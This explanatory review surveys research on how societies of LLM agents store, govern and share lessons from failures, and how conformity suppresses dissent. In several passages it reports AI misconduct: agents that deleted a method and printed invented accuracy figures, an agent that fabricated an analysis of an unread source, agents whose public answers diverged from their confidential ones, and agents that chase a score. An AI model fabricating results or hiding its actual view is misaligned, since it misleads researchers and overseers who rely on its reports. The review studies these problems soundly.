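A failed run may contain dozens of actions but has only one outcome, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which action mattered. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzles, including some that an early move can make unsolvable without warning. When later moves stopped working, agents mostly concluded that they had missed a click. If the researchers told them that the position was lost, they started again, but most reached another dead end whether or not they had a memory of the failed attempt.

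Success can be just as hard to explain. In a robot task from *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), an agent had to put a pen in a holder. In four of seven training successes, the official success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in place. The advice recorded in the agent's memory was to make late adjustments, with a caveat that they might not have caused the successes. The agent succeeded in 5 of 20 tests with this advice, so the caveat does not seem to have helped much.

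*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of wrong diagnoses. It shares some authors with the memory-tampering study. It covered three kinds of system, ten models and four environments. The agents started with an empty memory and worked through tasks that the same model had already failed three times. They could learn only from further failures, and they weren't told whether a run had succeeded or what the right answer was.

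After each update, the agent retried the task it had just failed, and the researchers tested its memory on new tasks at intervals. The lessons often fixed the original failure, but on new tasks they helped little and sometimes made performance worse, even after 800 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then inspected the lessons by hand. Depending on the model and environment, 25% to 53% of the updates they reviewed named a wrong or invented cause. In 20% to 44%, the update praised an action that had contributed to the failure, such as an exhaustive search that used up the agent's budget. Other updates lost a condition when they were saved to memory, so that "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generally made fewer of these errors but still named a wrong cause in 25% to 39% of updates.

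These rates come from a harsh test, because the agents did not know when they had failed and could easily mistake a bad action for a good one. A research agent usually has error messages or measurements to go on. The researchers also tried keeping only lessons they had verified by hand, which were true but tied to the details of one task. With these lessons, the agents did somewhat better on the original tasks, but in four of five set-ups they did no better on new tasks than agents with no memory.

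*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often related failures recur. The system is meant for a Vietnamese tutoring service, but in one test of its memory, an agent worked through 500 financial calculations and added lessons as it went. It failed 142 of them. Of these failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure, and 17 resembled 20 or more later failures.

The researchers counted two failures as related if a language model's numerical representations of their descriptions were similar enough, so the exact figures depend on the threshold they chose. They also made no comparison with an agent that stored no lessons, which might have repeated its mistakes even more often. The result still shows that storing a lesson after each failure was far from enough to stop that type of failure.

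*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that research agents tend to reduce a failure log to a single guess and then make small changes based on it. As a remedy, it proposes that they consider several possible causes before choosing a repair. In the EEG example, where three neural networks timed out, an agent doing this would have listed the choice of method as a possible cause, alongside the batch size and the number of steps.

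### Correct lessons in the wrong situation

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules learned from past failures can do harm when an agent always has them in view, because it must decide at every step whether each one applies. For example, "If repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query" is good advice when searches are failing, but can do harm the rest of the time. The paper describes an agent in a simulated online shop that found a product matching its instructions but never bought anything, because three rules from earlier failures kept it comparing alternatives.

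The agent's rules came from ACE, a method that builds up a "playbook" of advice and keeps it in the agent's prompt. To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues built a playbook from 50 tasks, removed the lessons about failures and tested both versions on 50 other tasks. Without those lessons, the average reward in the online shop rose from 0.335 to 0.391, and the share of steps that agents completed in a set of recorded web tasks rose from 56% to 64%. So on average, the lessons did more harm when the failure they warned about was absent than good when it was present. The full playbook was still better than none, since an agent without one earned an average of only 0.186 in the shop.

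Lessons retrieved from similar work can still do harm. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) looks at 76 programming tasks that agents solved three times out of three without memory. With memory, agents failed some of these tasks, and manual inspection found 115 failures that a stored item had visibly influenced. Often the item rested on assumptions that did not fit the current task. This was most common when the history came from related work, where an old solution is more likely to look right.

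In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong lessons from valid ones that are misapplied. They collected 355 cases in which an agent using one of five memory methods failed a task it had solved three times without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory to look for the point where they diverged. It attributed 70 failures to a wrong lesson, 41 to a valid lesson applied outside its scope, 45 to the misuse of a valid lesson and 28 to following one lesson when a better one was available.

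The model found no link to memory in the remaining 171 cases, nearly half the total. Agents' results vary from run to run, and when Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Some failures that seem to be caused by memory are therefore due to chance, and a study without such reruns will overestimate the harm.

### Showing a lesson when its failure occurs

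Ji and colleagues built a system, also called Sentry, that keeps failure lessons out of the agent's prompt unless the agent shows signs of trouble. It first checks whether the agent's next action is valid and, if not, asks for a corrected one. If the action is valid, it examines the last five steps for problems such as repeated actions or claims that the evidence does not support. If it finds any, it records the type of failure, some labels and the evidence, then retrieves up to five lessons that match this diagnosis and uses them to advise the agent on its next step.

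The researchers varied what the agent could see, using tasks that had not contributed to the initial playbook:

| What the agent had | Online shop (average reward) | Recorded web tasks (share of steps completed) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.186 | 42% |
| Sentry without stored lessons | 0.251 | 53% |
| Sentry with a fixed playbook | 0.364 | 65% |
| The same, with the whole playbook always in view | 0.296 | 60% |
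| Sentry with a playbook that keeps growing | 0.495 | 73% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the playbook was always in view. Keeping it in view removed more than half of the stored lessons' gain in the shop and a little under half on the web tasks.

In another test, Ji and colleagues copied agents at 200 points where Sentry would have intervened, then let one copy continue alone and advised the other. The advised copy ended with a higher score in 74 pairs and a lower one in 25, and the rest tied. Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Most of the experiments ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, but a larger model also benefited from Sentry.

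This method suits failures that appear within a few steps and with little compute. It would not have prevented the repeated tests of 100 epochs, because a monitor can diagnose overfitting only after the training run has used its budget. A mistake that uses a lot of compute needs a check before the experiment starts, like the Code Fixer's. Such a check could block any run with a forbidden setting, much as Waites's Critic is unable to open the sources. But someone would then have to lift the ban when the data or the model changed enough to make the setting worth trying again. The Criticizer is closer to Sentry, because it also intervenes only after signs of trouble and leaves no standing advice.

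### Checking a lesson before storing it

After giving advice, Sentry watches the next ten steps. It stores a new lesson only if the agent stops the faulty behaviour and returns to useful work. The part of the system that judges this has no access to the final score, so it can work on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Storing lessons without this check lowered the reward in the online shop from 0.468 to 0.343. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the share of tests passed fell from 38.5% to 33.5%. (These tests started with an empty playbook, so the scores differ from those in the table.)

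Human reviewers agreed with 82% of Sentry's judgements about whether an agent had recovered, but those judgements don't show whether the advice caused the recovery. In the test with copied agents, 60.5% of those given advice recovered, but so did 33.5% of those without it. Sentry would therefore have credited its advice for some recoveries that would have happened anyway, and stored lessons from them.

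Nguyen and colleagues verify the failure rather than the fix. Their system keeps a separate memory of failures and records one only if a program finds that the answer differs from a known correct answer. The system shows these records to the agent that writes new lessons, so that it can recognise recurring mistakes, but never to the agent doing the tasks. Accuracy on the financial calculations rose from 70% to 78% with this memory alone, and to 80.5% when the system could also revise, merge and delete old lessons. These results come from single runs, so the additional 2.5-point gain may not be reliable. Research rarely has a known correct answer to compare with, although a failed replication or a program's error message could sometimes be used instead.

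### Keeping the evidence within reach

Lee and colleagues accept that some stored lessons will be wrong and give agents a way to check them. In their system, WikiTrace, a language model reads each past run, summarizes why it seems to have succeeded or failed, and writes up to three lessons. Each lesson includes advice, the conditions for using it, its source run, and that run's outcome. It also links to the summary and to the complete, unedited record of the run.

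A new agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. It is instructed to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and to recheck the sources whenever an action fails. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that a lesson from a successful run recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links to their sources followed the lesson from the failed run and failed.

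Across eight sets of tasks, agents scored an average of 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On tasks they usually solved without memory, agents failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. The links raised the cost per task by 17%.

Some of the gain may come from a more sceptical prompt rather than from reading the evidence. Agents with links also had instructions to question their lessons, which the comparison group did not have. In the three simulated text worlds, the agents with links did better than the comparison group even in runs where they never opened a source, and they reported relying on fewer lessons. Testing agents with the instructions but no links would show how much of the improvement comes from the prompt. Still, in 43% of the runs where an agent opened a source, doing so changed its plan, and the advantage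 was largest when the agent had run into a problem.

In two of the text worlds, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and using both helped most. This agrees with Wang's small test on coupled equations but not with Zhao and colleagues, whose agents learned much more from successes. Lee and colleagues' study differs from Zhao and colleagues' in at least two ways that could explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues' system knew which runs had failed, and its runs came from a general set of training tasks, whereas Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that the model had failed repeatedly. Telling Zhao and colleagues' agents the outcomes helped only a little, so the choice of tasks may matter more.

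### Whether more memory is better

Nguyen and colleagues tested the simplest policy by letting ACE add lessons but never change or remove them. They trained it on 1,000 examples of labelling financial text. Accuracy peaked at 57% after 150 examples and had fallen to 7% by the end, when the playbook held 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Most of the collapse came from answers that the marking program could not read, which rose from 18% to 72% of the total. The agent ran on a very small model, and a stronger one would probably handle a longer playbook. In this case, though, the volume of advice seems to have done more damage than any particular lesson.

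A small memory can help even when the agent always sees it. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tests a system that keeps at most ten lessons from failures and ten from successes, and rewrites both lists after every 20 tasks. Over 720 tasks per condition, GPT-5.5 answered 68.1% correctly without memory, 71.0% with the failure lessons, 72.2% with the success lessons and 73.2% with both. All three kinds of memory beat having none, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Lessons from failures led the agent to look for more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it finish in fewer steps.

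This result may differ from Ji and colleagues' finding that permanent failure lessons did harm because the model was much stronger and many of the lessons were about general working habits, such as splitting a request into parts before searching. Those habits are useful on most tasks, while a rule for escaping one kind of loop is useful only in that loop. The same paper also gives published results for other memory methods on a separate benchmark, where ACE succeeded on 43% of tasks, an agent with no memory on 45%, and the best of the earlier methods on 68.5%.

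A system can store many lessons while showing an agent only a few at a time. Sentry's results improved as its playbook grew, but an agent never saw more than five lessons at once. WikiTrace stores far more text than competing systems and leaves most of it unopened.

Neither system has handled as much material as a large society would produce. WikiTrace built its memory from at most 54 runs per benchmark, or no more than 162 lessons, and put every lesson in the prompt so that the agent could not miss one. With thousands of runs, it would have to search for lessons instead, and the agent could again fail because the right one was never retrieved.

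## Deciding what becomes shared memory, and when

In Wang's experiments, every record the curator wrote went straight into the shared bank. That is acceptable when a few agents work on one problem and a person can read the whole bank in an hour. When hundreds of agents read the same records, one wrong entry can mislead many of them, so it matters more who decides what goes in. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the procedure for this decision a selection regime. Every society with lasting memory has one, even if it is only the default of accepting everything agents write.

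### Four selection regimes

| Regime | Who or what decides | What it can select for | What it misses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Nobody; every candidate stays | Ease of saving | Truth, quality, provenance | False entries persist and beliefs drift |
| Written principles | People write the rules and a program or model applies them | Compliance with the rules, at any scale | Whatever the rules leave out | Gaps in the rules; agents satisfy the wording but not the purpose |
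| Metrics or tests | A score or a test result | Measurable performance | Judgement, honesty, coherence, diversity | Agents chase the score or stop at a small local improvement |
| Human approval | A person or an appointed body | Judgement, coherence, distinct roles | Whatever the approver cannot evaluate | Long queues; the approver's own bias |

Cuadros and colleagues do not rank the regimes, because each suits different properties of a record. In the supplement project, for example, an agent had written "supplements tested, no effect" after a trial at a low dose. Without review, that note would enter shared memory unchanged. Under written principles, a rule requiring every result to state its dose would stop the note, but a rule requiring a link to the data would let it through. An automatic test might rerun the analysis, get the same numbers and accept the note. A human approver who knows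 the subject would probably ask about the dose, while one who doesn't might be satisfied with the rerun.

Cuadros and colleagues give two examples of the regime of written principles, both from model training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles. Both change the model rather than a store of records, so they are weak evidence about how the regime would work for memory. For the regime of tests, Sentry is a closer example. Its check for recovery improved its results but could also let in lessons that had contributed nothing.

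Human approval is slow. If 10,000 agents each proposed one record a week and an approver spent two minutes on each, reviewing them would take 333 hours a week, or about eight full-time people. A large society would probably have to combine regimes, for instance by using tests to reject what they can and sending a person only the records that need judgement. Cuadros and colleagues call for a controlled comparison of no review, automatic selection and human approval on the same task, which their article does not attempt.

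### From private note to shared record

The same article divides memory into four layers, so that only one needs full review. Each of an agent's notes goes to a layer according to its use, and most stay there. The supplement trial would produce material for all four.

While the trial runs, the agent uses project-continuity memory to record which animals have had which dose and which analysis comes next. Whoever takes over the project needs these notes for a few days or weeks. Keeping these notes separate stops a temporary instruction, such as "use the low dose for now", from becoming a general rule.

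The agent may also learn something about its own job, such as that its usual statistical test misses small effects. This belongs in agent-local memory, which is private by default, partly to protect specialisation. An agent that criticises experimental designs and one that searches archives are useful because they work differently, and Cuadros and colleagues expect them to become alike if every habit of one spreads to the other.

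The measurements and logs go into archive memory. Other agents can look them up and see where they came from. Nobody has to approve them, because reading every old file before anyone could use it would take up all the approvers' time.

The finding could affect other projects, so the agent proposes it for shared institutional memory and attaches a link to the archived measurements as evidence. A reviewer compares the proposal with that evidence and with existing records. Suppose the first draft reads "supplements do not lengthen life". The reviewer rejects it because the trial covered only one dose, then accepts a revision that reads "no effect at the low dose; higher doses untested". The shared record now has a provenance: who drafted it, what evidence supports it, who approved it, and that an earlier draft was rejected.

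Two months later, another agent runs the trial at a higher dose and finds an effect. A new version of the record supersedes the old one, which stays readable. An agent whose plan relied on the old version can then see what changed and check whether the plan still makes sense. Overwriting the old version would erase the evidence that the society once relied on it, and Cuadros and colleagues argue that the correction is itself worth remembering. The search system has to return the current version first, because otherwise an agent could mistake an old error for an approved record.

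### What one running system recorded

Cuadros and colleagues report traces from one running system of agents to support the design. By late April 2026, its shared memory held 12 event records, ten of them approved. It also held eight principles, all of which the system's human operator had approved.

Before these rules existed, the system saved notes to an automatic memory file. Three false entries stayed there until an audit, probably because all three were plausible. The system's registry, which lists its memory stores and their versions, now labels the file "unselected", but agents may still act on what it contains. The audit did not count the correct entries, so the file's error rate is unknown.

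One new version of the registry itself failed review because of defects, and a revised version passed. Readers can see both results, which shows that the process can reject a version and keep a record of the rejection. In another case, a new agent gained access to the shared events and principles while keeping its role and private memory separate. Nobody measured whether it continued to behave differently from the others.

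The most informative case came after the rules were in force, when an agent invented an analysis of a source it had not read. The system recorded the incident, and the operator approved a new principle that agents should abstain rather than make something up. Cuadros and colleagues conclude that governance works less as a barrier against errors than as a way to learn from them. But their account ends with the new principle, and showing that the agents learned would require evidence of fewer fabrications afterwards. Agents can read a recorded lesson and still repeat the mistake, as the Amazon agent did with its 100 epochs.

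The system is also very small. One person can read 20 records in an afternoon, so the system shows little about how approval would work in a society that produces thousands.

### Records as a by-product of checked work

The document-writing system that Waites built checks each draft automatically and records its provenance without extra effort, saving the Corroborator's verdict and the Critic's score along with the project and revision number. Drafts stay inside their project, and other projects can use a finished document only if a user promotes it.

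The Corroborator found at least one unsupported claim in 381 of 733 documents (52%). Many of these were early drafts that agents later corrected, but without review, every other project could have read them. Tossing a coin would also split the documents nearly evenly between passes and failures, so the split does not show that the Corroborator can tell good documents from bad ones, although Waites takes it as a sign that it can. To test this, an independent reader would have to recheck a sample of the verdicts.

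A system may also save less automatically than its designers assume. When Waites's agents tried to document the system's own workings, including its memory, the Corroborator rejected the results of six projects in a row. One draft claimed "comprehensive provenance tracking", but the sources described no stored chain that linked the documents together. Waites fixed the problem by improving the documentation, without changing the software. No one has yet tested whether agents write better documents when they can retrieve old ones.

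### Memory as a separate layer of software

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, would give these decisions to middleware, software that sits between the agents and their storage, instead of leaving them to individual agents. In their example, a coding agent learns from a painful failure that one service's test settings must never be copied to the live system. If the lesson stays in one developer's tool, the team's other agents never see it, and nobody can review or correct it.

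When an agent submits a new record, the middleware compares it with existing records. It can add the new record, use it to update an existing one, merge the two, let it supersede the old one, quarantine it or reject it. Quarantine is a useful alternative to accepting or rejecting a record outright. For example, the system could keep agents from acting on the note about supplements until somebody supplied the dose.

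Records start private in ALTK-Evolve, IBM's open-source version of this design. Agents can retrieve records, save new ones and delete their own, but merging and inspection are available only through separate interfaces meant for people. This keeps an agent from quietly rewriting the shared memory. An agent can still publish its own records without approval, and Jayaram and colleagues list a process for promoting private records as future work.

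Before merging, the system makes lessons more general, so that "a named playlist" becomes "a target playlist". This helps an agent apply a lesson to similar tasks, but in research it could remove the detail that matters most, such as the dose. Each record has a separate field for the conditions under which the lesson applies, which would solve the problem if the extraction step filled it in correctly.

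Jayaram and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld with agents running GPT-4.1. The agents completed 73.2% of tasks with memory and 69.6% without it. The share of scenarios in which they completed every related task rose from 50.0% without memory to 64.3% with it. The test did not include agents whose memory simply kept every lesson, so it supports having a memory but provides little evidence about whether careful merging is worth the effort.

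Several rules are still undecided, including when a new record should replace an old one, when both should stay, and whether other agents can see a new record at once, after merging, or only after approval.

### How fast sharing can mislead a group

Two older lines of simulation suggest that a delay before sharing can help a group find the right answer. The simulated researchers follow simple rules and are not language models.

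*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) starts with the history of research on stomach ulcers. Some researchers suspected that bacteria cause ulcers long before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed it. But in 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most of the field dropped the idea for decades. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, some might have kept looking.

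*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains how Zollman's models work. Each researcher chooses between method A, which is known to succeed half the time, and method B, which is slightly better. The researchers know only that B is either better or worse than A by a given amount. In every round, they use the method they currently favour, then update their beliefs with their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They learn nothing new from trials of A, so once everyone is using A, they never switch back to B.

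Suppose four labs know that B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and the true rate is 60%. They start between 55% and 80% confident that B is better, so all four try it ten times. Lab 1 is unlucky and gets three successes and seven failures, while the others get five of each. Every success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and every failure divides them by 1.5. Lab 1 has four more failures than successes, so its odds fall to about a fifth of what they were. The other labs' successes and failures cancel out, so their odds don't change.

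If all four labs see all the results, their confidence that B is better drops below 50% and they all switch to A. If they are instead arranged in a ring, each lab sees only its own results and those of its two neighbours. Lab 3 is opposite Lab 1, so it does not see the bad batch and keeps using B. The table shows each lab's confidence that B is better, assuming that every later batch of B has the expected six successes.

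| Lab | Start | All share: after the bad round | Ring: after the bad round | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 35% | 73% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 70% | 32% | 70% | 84% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 80% | 44% | 44% | 64% | 90% | 98% |

With full sharing, the labs stay at the values in the third column. In the ring, Lab 3's results bring Lab 4 back to B after one round and Lab 2 back after two. Lab 1 returns to B in the third round.

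The example depends on the other labs having mediocre results in the same round. If each had recorded the expected six successes, the pooled evidence would have favoured B and full sharing would have done no harm. A group that pools everything goes wrong only if the pooled evidence is misleading, which becomes less likely as more evidence accumulates.

### When the effect weakens

Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far this matters by rerunning the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. They varied B's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from one to 6,000, and the size of the group from four to 100. Sparse communication made the group more reliable only when there were few researchers, each round had few trials and the two methods were almost equally good; otherwise it only slowed the researchers down.

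Zollman's own simulations used success rates of 50% and 50.1%. A single researcher would need about 250,000 trials before the typical error from chance was as small as that difference. Some research by agents resembles this situation, because an experiment that occupies several processors for 15 hours, like those in Amazon's System A, may run only once, and the versions being compared are often nearly equal. When experiments take minutes, it is safer to repeat them and share everything. If only three labs work on a question, the group size that matters for the model is three, even in a society of thousands of agents.

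The starting beliefs matter too. The model sets them at random, so some researchers begin with more faith in B than others. Asaria and colleagues point out that agents start out much alike, even when they run on different companies' AI models. If all four labs had started at 55%, slow communication would have had less disagreement to preserve.

Zollman found a second way to preserve diversity, which is to give researchers opinions that take a lot of evidence to change. Either method works on its own, but when both are used, the researchers keep their different views indefinitely and never settle on the better theory. A society that appoints stubborn skeptics and also restricts communication therefore risks never reaching agreement. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* raises the same concern, that measures to protect diversity can delay agreement on a theory that is already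 successful. In a later survey, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

Lazer and Friedman reach a similar result in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, although no one in their 2007 model is misled by chance results. The agents work on a problem that has several good solutions, and small changes to one of these do not lead to the best. Less successful agents copy more successful ones. Networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run and worse in the long run, because everyone copied an early success and stopped exploring.

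A training recipe with two settings shows why. Suppose it scores 6 with both settings low, 4 with only one high, and 9 with both high. An agent that starts with both low and changes one setting at a time sees the score drop to 4, so it keeps both low. An agent that starts with one high is one change away from the best recipe, but if it learns of the 6 first, it copies that recipe and gets stuck there too. If it learns of the 6 later, it may already have found the 9, which every agent can then copy.

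Here the group needs agents that try different starting points and have time to improve them. The periodic conferences in Research City are meant to provide that time. More data would not help, because the scores are exact.

### What agents gained from sharing papers

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, found that sharing papers helped language model agents. They set up a server where groups of agents, called laboratories, post their papers and search those of others. The laboratories looked for prompting methods that would help a small model, GPT-4o mini, solve more of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Without these methods, the model solved 70.2%.

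One laboratory worked alone and wrote 40 papers in a row. When it could consult its own earlier papers, its best method reached 78.2% on a set of 500 problems. Without them, progress stalled after about ten papers, at 73.4% to 73.8%, a difference of at least 22 problems. Each figure is the best of many attempts on the same problems, so it is higher than it would be on new ones, but this applies to both conditions. The comparison is good evidence for keeping a memory, but weaker evidence for sharing between laboratories, because it involved only one.

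Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories side by side, each with immediate access to the others' papers. The best method reached 79.8%, at a total cost of $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. But three laboratories make three times as many attempts, which raises the best score even if they learn nothing from one another. A fairer comparison is between averages, which were 78.7% for the three laboratories that shared papers and 77.4% for three further runs in which a laboratory worked alone. This gain of six or seven problems is small enough to be due to chance.

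Sharing also seemed to speed up progress. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers each, they wrote 21 in total, so sharing saved time but hardly any work. Schmidgall and Moor report that the laboratories sometimes duplicated one another's experiments.

The server made papers available without review as soon as a laboratory submitted them. Some papers contained invented results. An agent repairing faulty code sometimes deleted the method being tested and printed plausible accuracy figures instead. People checked the code and output before Schmidgall and Moor reported any score, but other laboratories could read papers that nobody had checked. The agents' models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, so the rate of invented results may have changed since.

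This is all consistent with the simulations. Zollman's model and Lazer and Friedman's both predict that sharing speeds up early progress, and that any harm appears later, once a group has settled on an approach. A test for that harm would need to give two groups of agents the same budget, delay sharing in one, and run both until neither improves.

### Sharing a finding along with its conditions

A society can also vary what it shares and with whom. In *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), several researcher agents each work on a whole task, and a leader agent passes findings between them. Each finding records what the agent observed, how it interprets the observation, the conditions it tested, what remains uncertain, and references to the files. For the supplement trial, the observation would be that treated and untreated animals lived equally long, and the interpretation would be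 that supplements do not work. If the conditions included "low dose only", another agent could accept the observation but doubt the interpretation.

The leader labels each finding as a problem or as positive. A problem is an unresolved failure or risk, and the leader may pass it to at most one agent besides the one that reported it. Zhou and colleagues worry that the whole team would otherwise start working on the same uncertain diagnosis. The leader can send a positive finding, which its sender considers well supported, to every agent it is relevant to. To change a label from problem to positive, the leader must cite at least one new piece of evidence. The software checks that the reference exists but not that it proves the point. Agents can look up public records themselves, so the limit slows the spread of a problem without keeping it secret.

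Agents that receive a finding decide for themselves whether to adopt, adapt, reject or postpone it, and they can test borrowed code in a separate folder. This preserves some of the independence that is needed according to the simulations, though agents don't have to run the test.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of organising four agents working in parallel to make programs for graphics processors run faster. The agents worked independently, shared findings, or shared findings and had specialised roles. The table gives the final program's running time in milliseconds, so lower is better.

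| Model and task | Independent | Sharing | Sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6-Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6-Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6-Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

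On an eighth combination, Luna with task L3P10, all three set-ups failed. Sharing alone produced a faster program in five of the seven other cases and a slower one in two, both with Luna, by 31% and 13%. Sharing with roles was best in all seven, as one would expect if sharing makes agents too similar and roles keep them different. Lazer and Friedman's model fits this kind of task better than Zollman's, because a program's speed is easy to measure accurately but small changes may not lead to the fastest design.

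Other explanations are possible. Each number comes from a single run, and agents' results vary a good deal between runs. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how different the agents' approaches were. They also did not test roles without sharing, so the roles might have helped just as much on their own. They did not compare their five-part findings with plain messages, or remove the limit on passing problems around.

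The system also has a slower kind of sharing. After a task ends, the leader reviews the work and proposes changes to the researchers' stored knowledge, skills and general approach. Agents on later tasks start from the revised versions, while those already at work keep the old ones. Before publishing a change, the software checks its format and references, and that nobody has updated the same material in the meantime. It does not require evidence that the change helps, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet measured whether these changes improve later teams' work.

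## Why agents withhold disagreement

Slower communication can preserve disagreement between labs, but only if the agents that disagree say so. In Zollman's simulations, every lab reports its results honestly. A language model may instead state the majority's answer in a discussion and give a different one in private. Suppose five agents review the supplement project and four consider the question settled. The fifth has noticed the low dose but goes along with the others. The record then shows a unanimous decision, and a later reader has no sign that one reviewer had a reason to doubt it.

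In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. His subjects went along with the group on about 32% of these trials, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses that figure as a baseline for language models. In its version of the test, the model answers after reading a prompt that lists seven earlier participants who all chose the same wrong option. This kind of test cannot show whether the model would answer correctly in private, so other researchers collect both a public and a private answer from the same agent.

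### Public and private answers

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), two agents discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At every turn, each agent wrote a public response and a second one that its prompt described as confidential. Some prompts gave one agent a reason to agree, such as a past favour or a future decision that depended on the other agent, but none told the agents to agree.

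That agent's public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8% of turns without such a reason and in 39.9% with one. When the added background supported the agent's own position, they differed in only 0.5% of turns, so the extra text alone does not explain the rise. The rate varied widely across the ten models. When the pressure came from a shared past, it was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

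*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested groups of 20 agents, 16 of which were prompted to privately object to a policy, such as a full return to the office. Their prompts also said that they wanted to fit in and that most people seemed to support the policy. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the objectors conformed in public, and 52% to 92% still did when both of those lines were removed. These rates are rough because a program scored the agents' public statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conformity. Human raters agreed with 82% of the program's classifications.

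YS then had one participant object openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same. Although most of the group had the same objections, open opposition rose substantially in at most 26% of the scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o.

In both studies the agents' views came from their prompts, so an agent that dropped its view may only have given more weight to another part of the prompt. The studies show that public and private answers can differ, but not how this affects a group's chances of finding the right answer.

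### When a correct minority can grow

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, address that question with a mathematical model. Its agents follow probabilistic rules and are not language models. Each has a private belief, correct or incorrect, and makes a public statement that may differ from it. In each round, an agent sees statements from several others. If most of these agree with its belief, it states that belief. Otherwise it either states its belief anyway or withholds it and states the majority's answer. An agent that withholds its belief may come to believe what it stated, while one that states its belief may reconsider after seeing others disagree.

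| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Withholding rate: how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer | 0.4 or 0.7 |
| a | Internalization: how often an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer as its belief | 0.5 |
| ρ | Readiness to reconsider; the chance of reconsidering is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree | 1 |
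| r | How often an agent that reconsiders ends up with the correct answer | 0.8 |
| γ | Net correction, ρ(2r − 1) | 0.6 |

The hardest case is a group in which nearly everyone is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 agents hold the correct answer and the withholding rate is 0.4, eight of the 20 withhold their answer and 12 state it. Four of the eight adopt the majority's answer. All of the 12 reconsider, because almost every statement they see contradicts their answer, and a fifth of them (2.4 on average) end up wrong.

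But the other agents can see those 12 statements too. They make up 1.2% of all statements, so about 1.2% of the incorrect agents, or roughly 12, reconsider. Of these, 80% (9.6) reach the correct answer. The minority gains more members than it loses. With a withholding rate of 0.7, it shrinks:

| For 20 agents with the correct answer | c = 0.4 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | 8 | 14 |
| State it | 12 | 6 |
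| Lost through internalization | 4 | 7 |
| Lost through reconsidering | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gained from the incorrect majority | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Net change | +3.2 | −3.4 |

The same reasoning works for any values. For each agent in the correct minority, the minority loses ca through internalization and (1 − c)ρ(1 − r) through reconsidering, and gains (1 − c)ρr. Subtracting the second loss from the gain leaves (1 − c)ρ(2r − 1), which is (1 − c)γ. The minority therefore grows only if

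(1 − c)γ > ca.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for c gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a).

In the example, c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. A correct minority recovers at c = 0.4 and dies out at c = 0.7.

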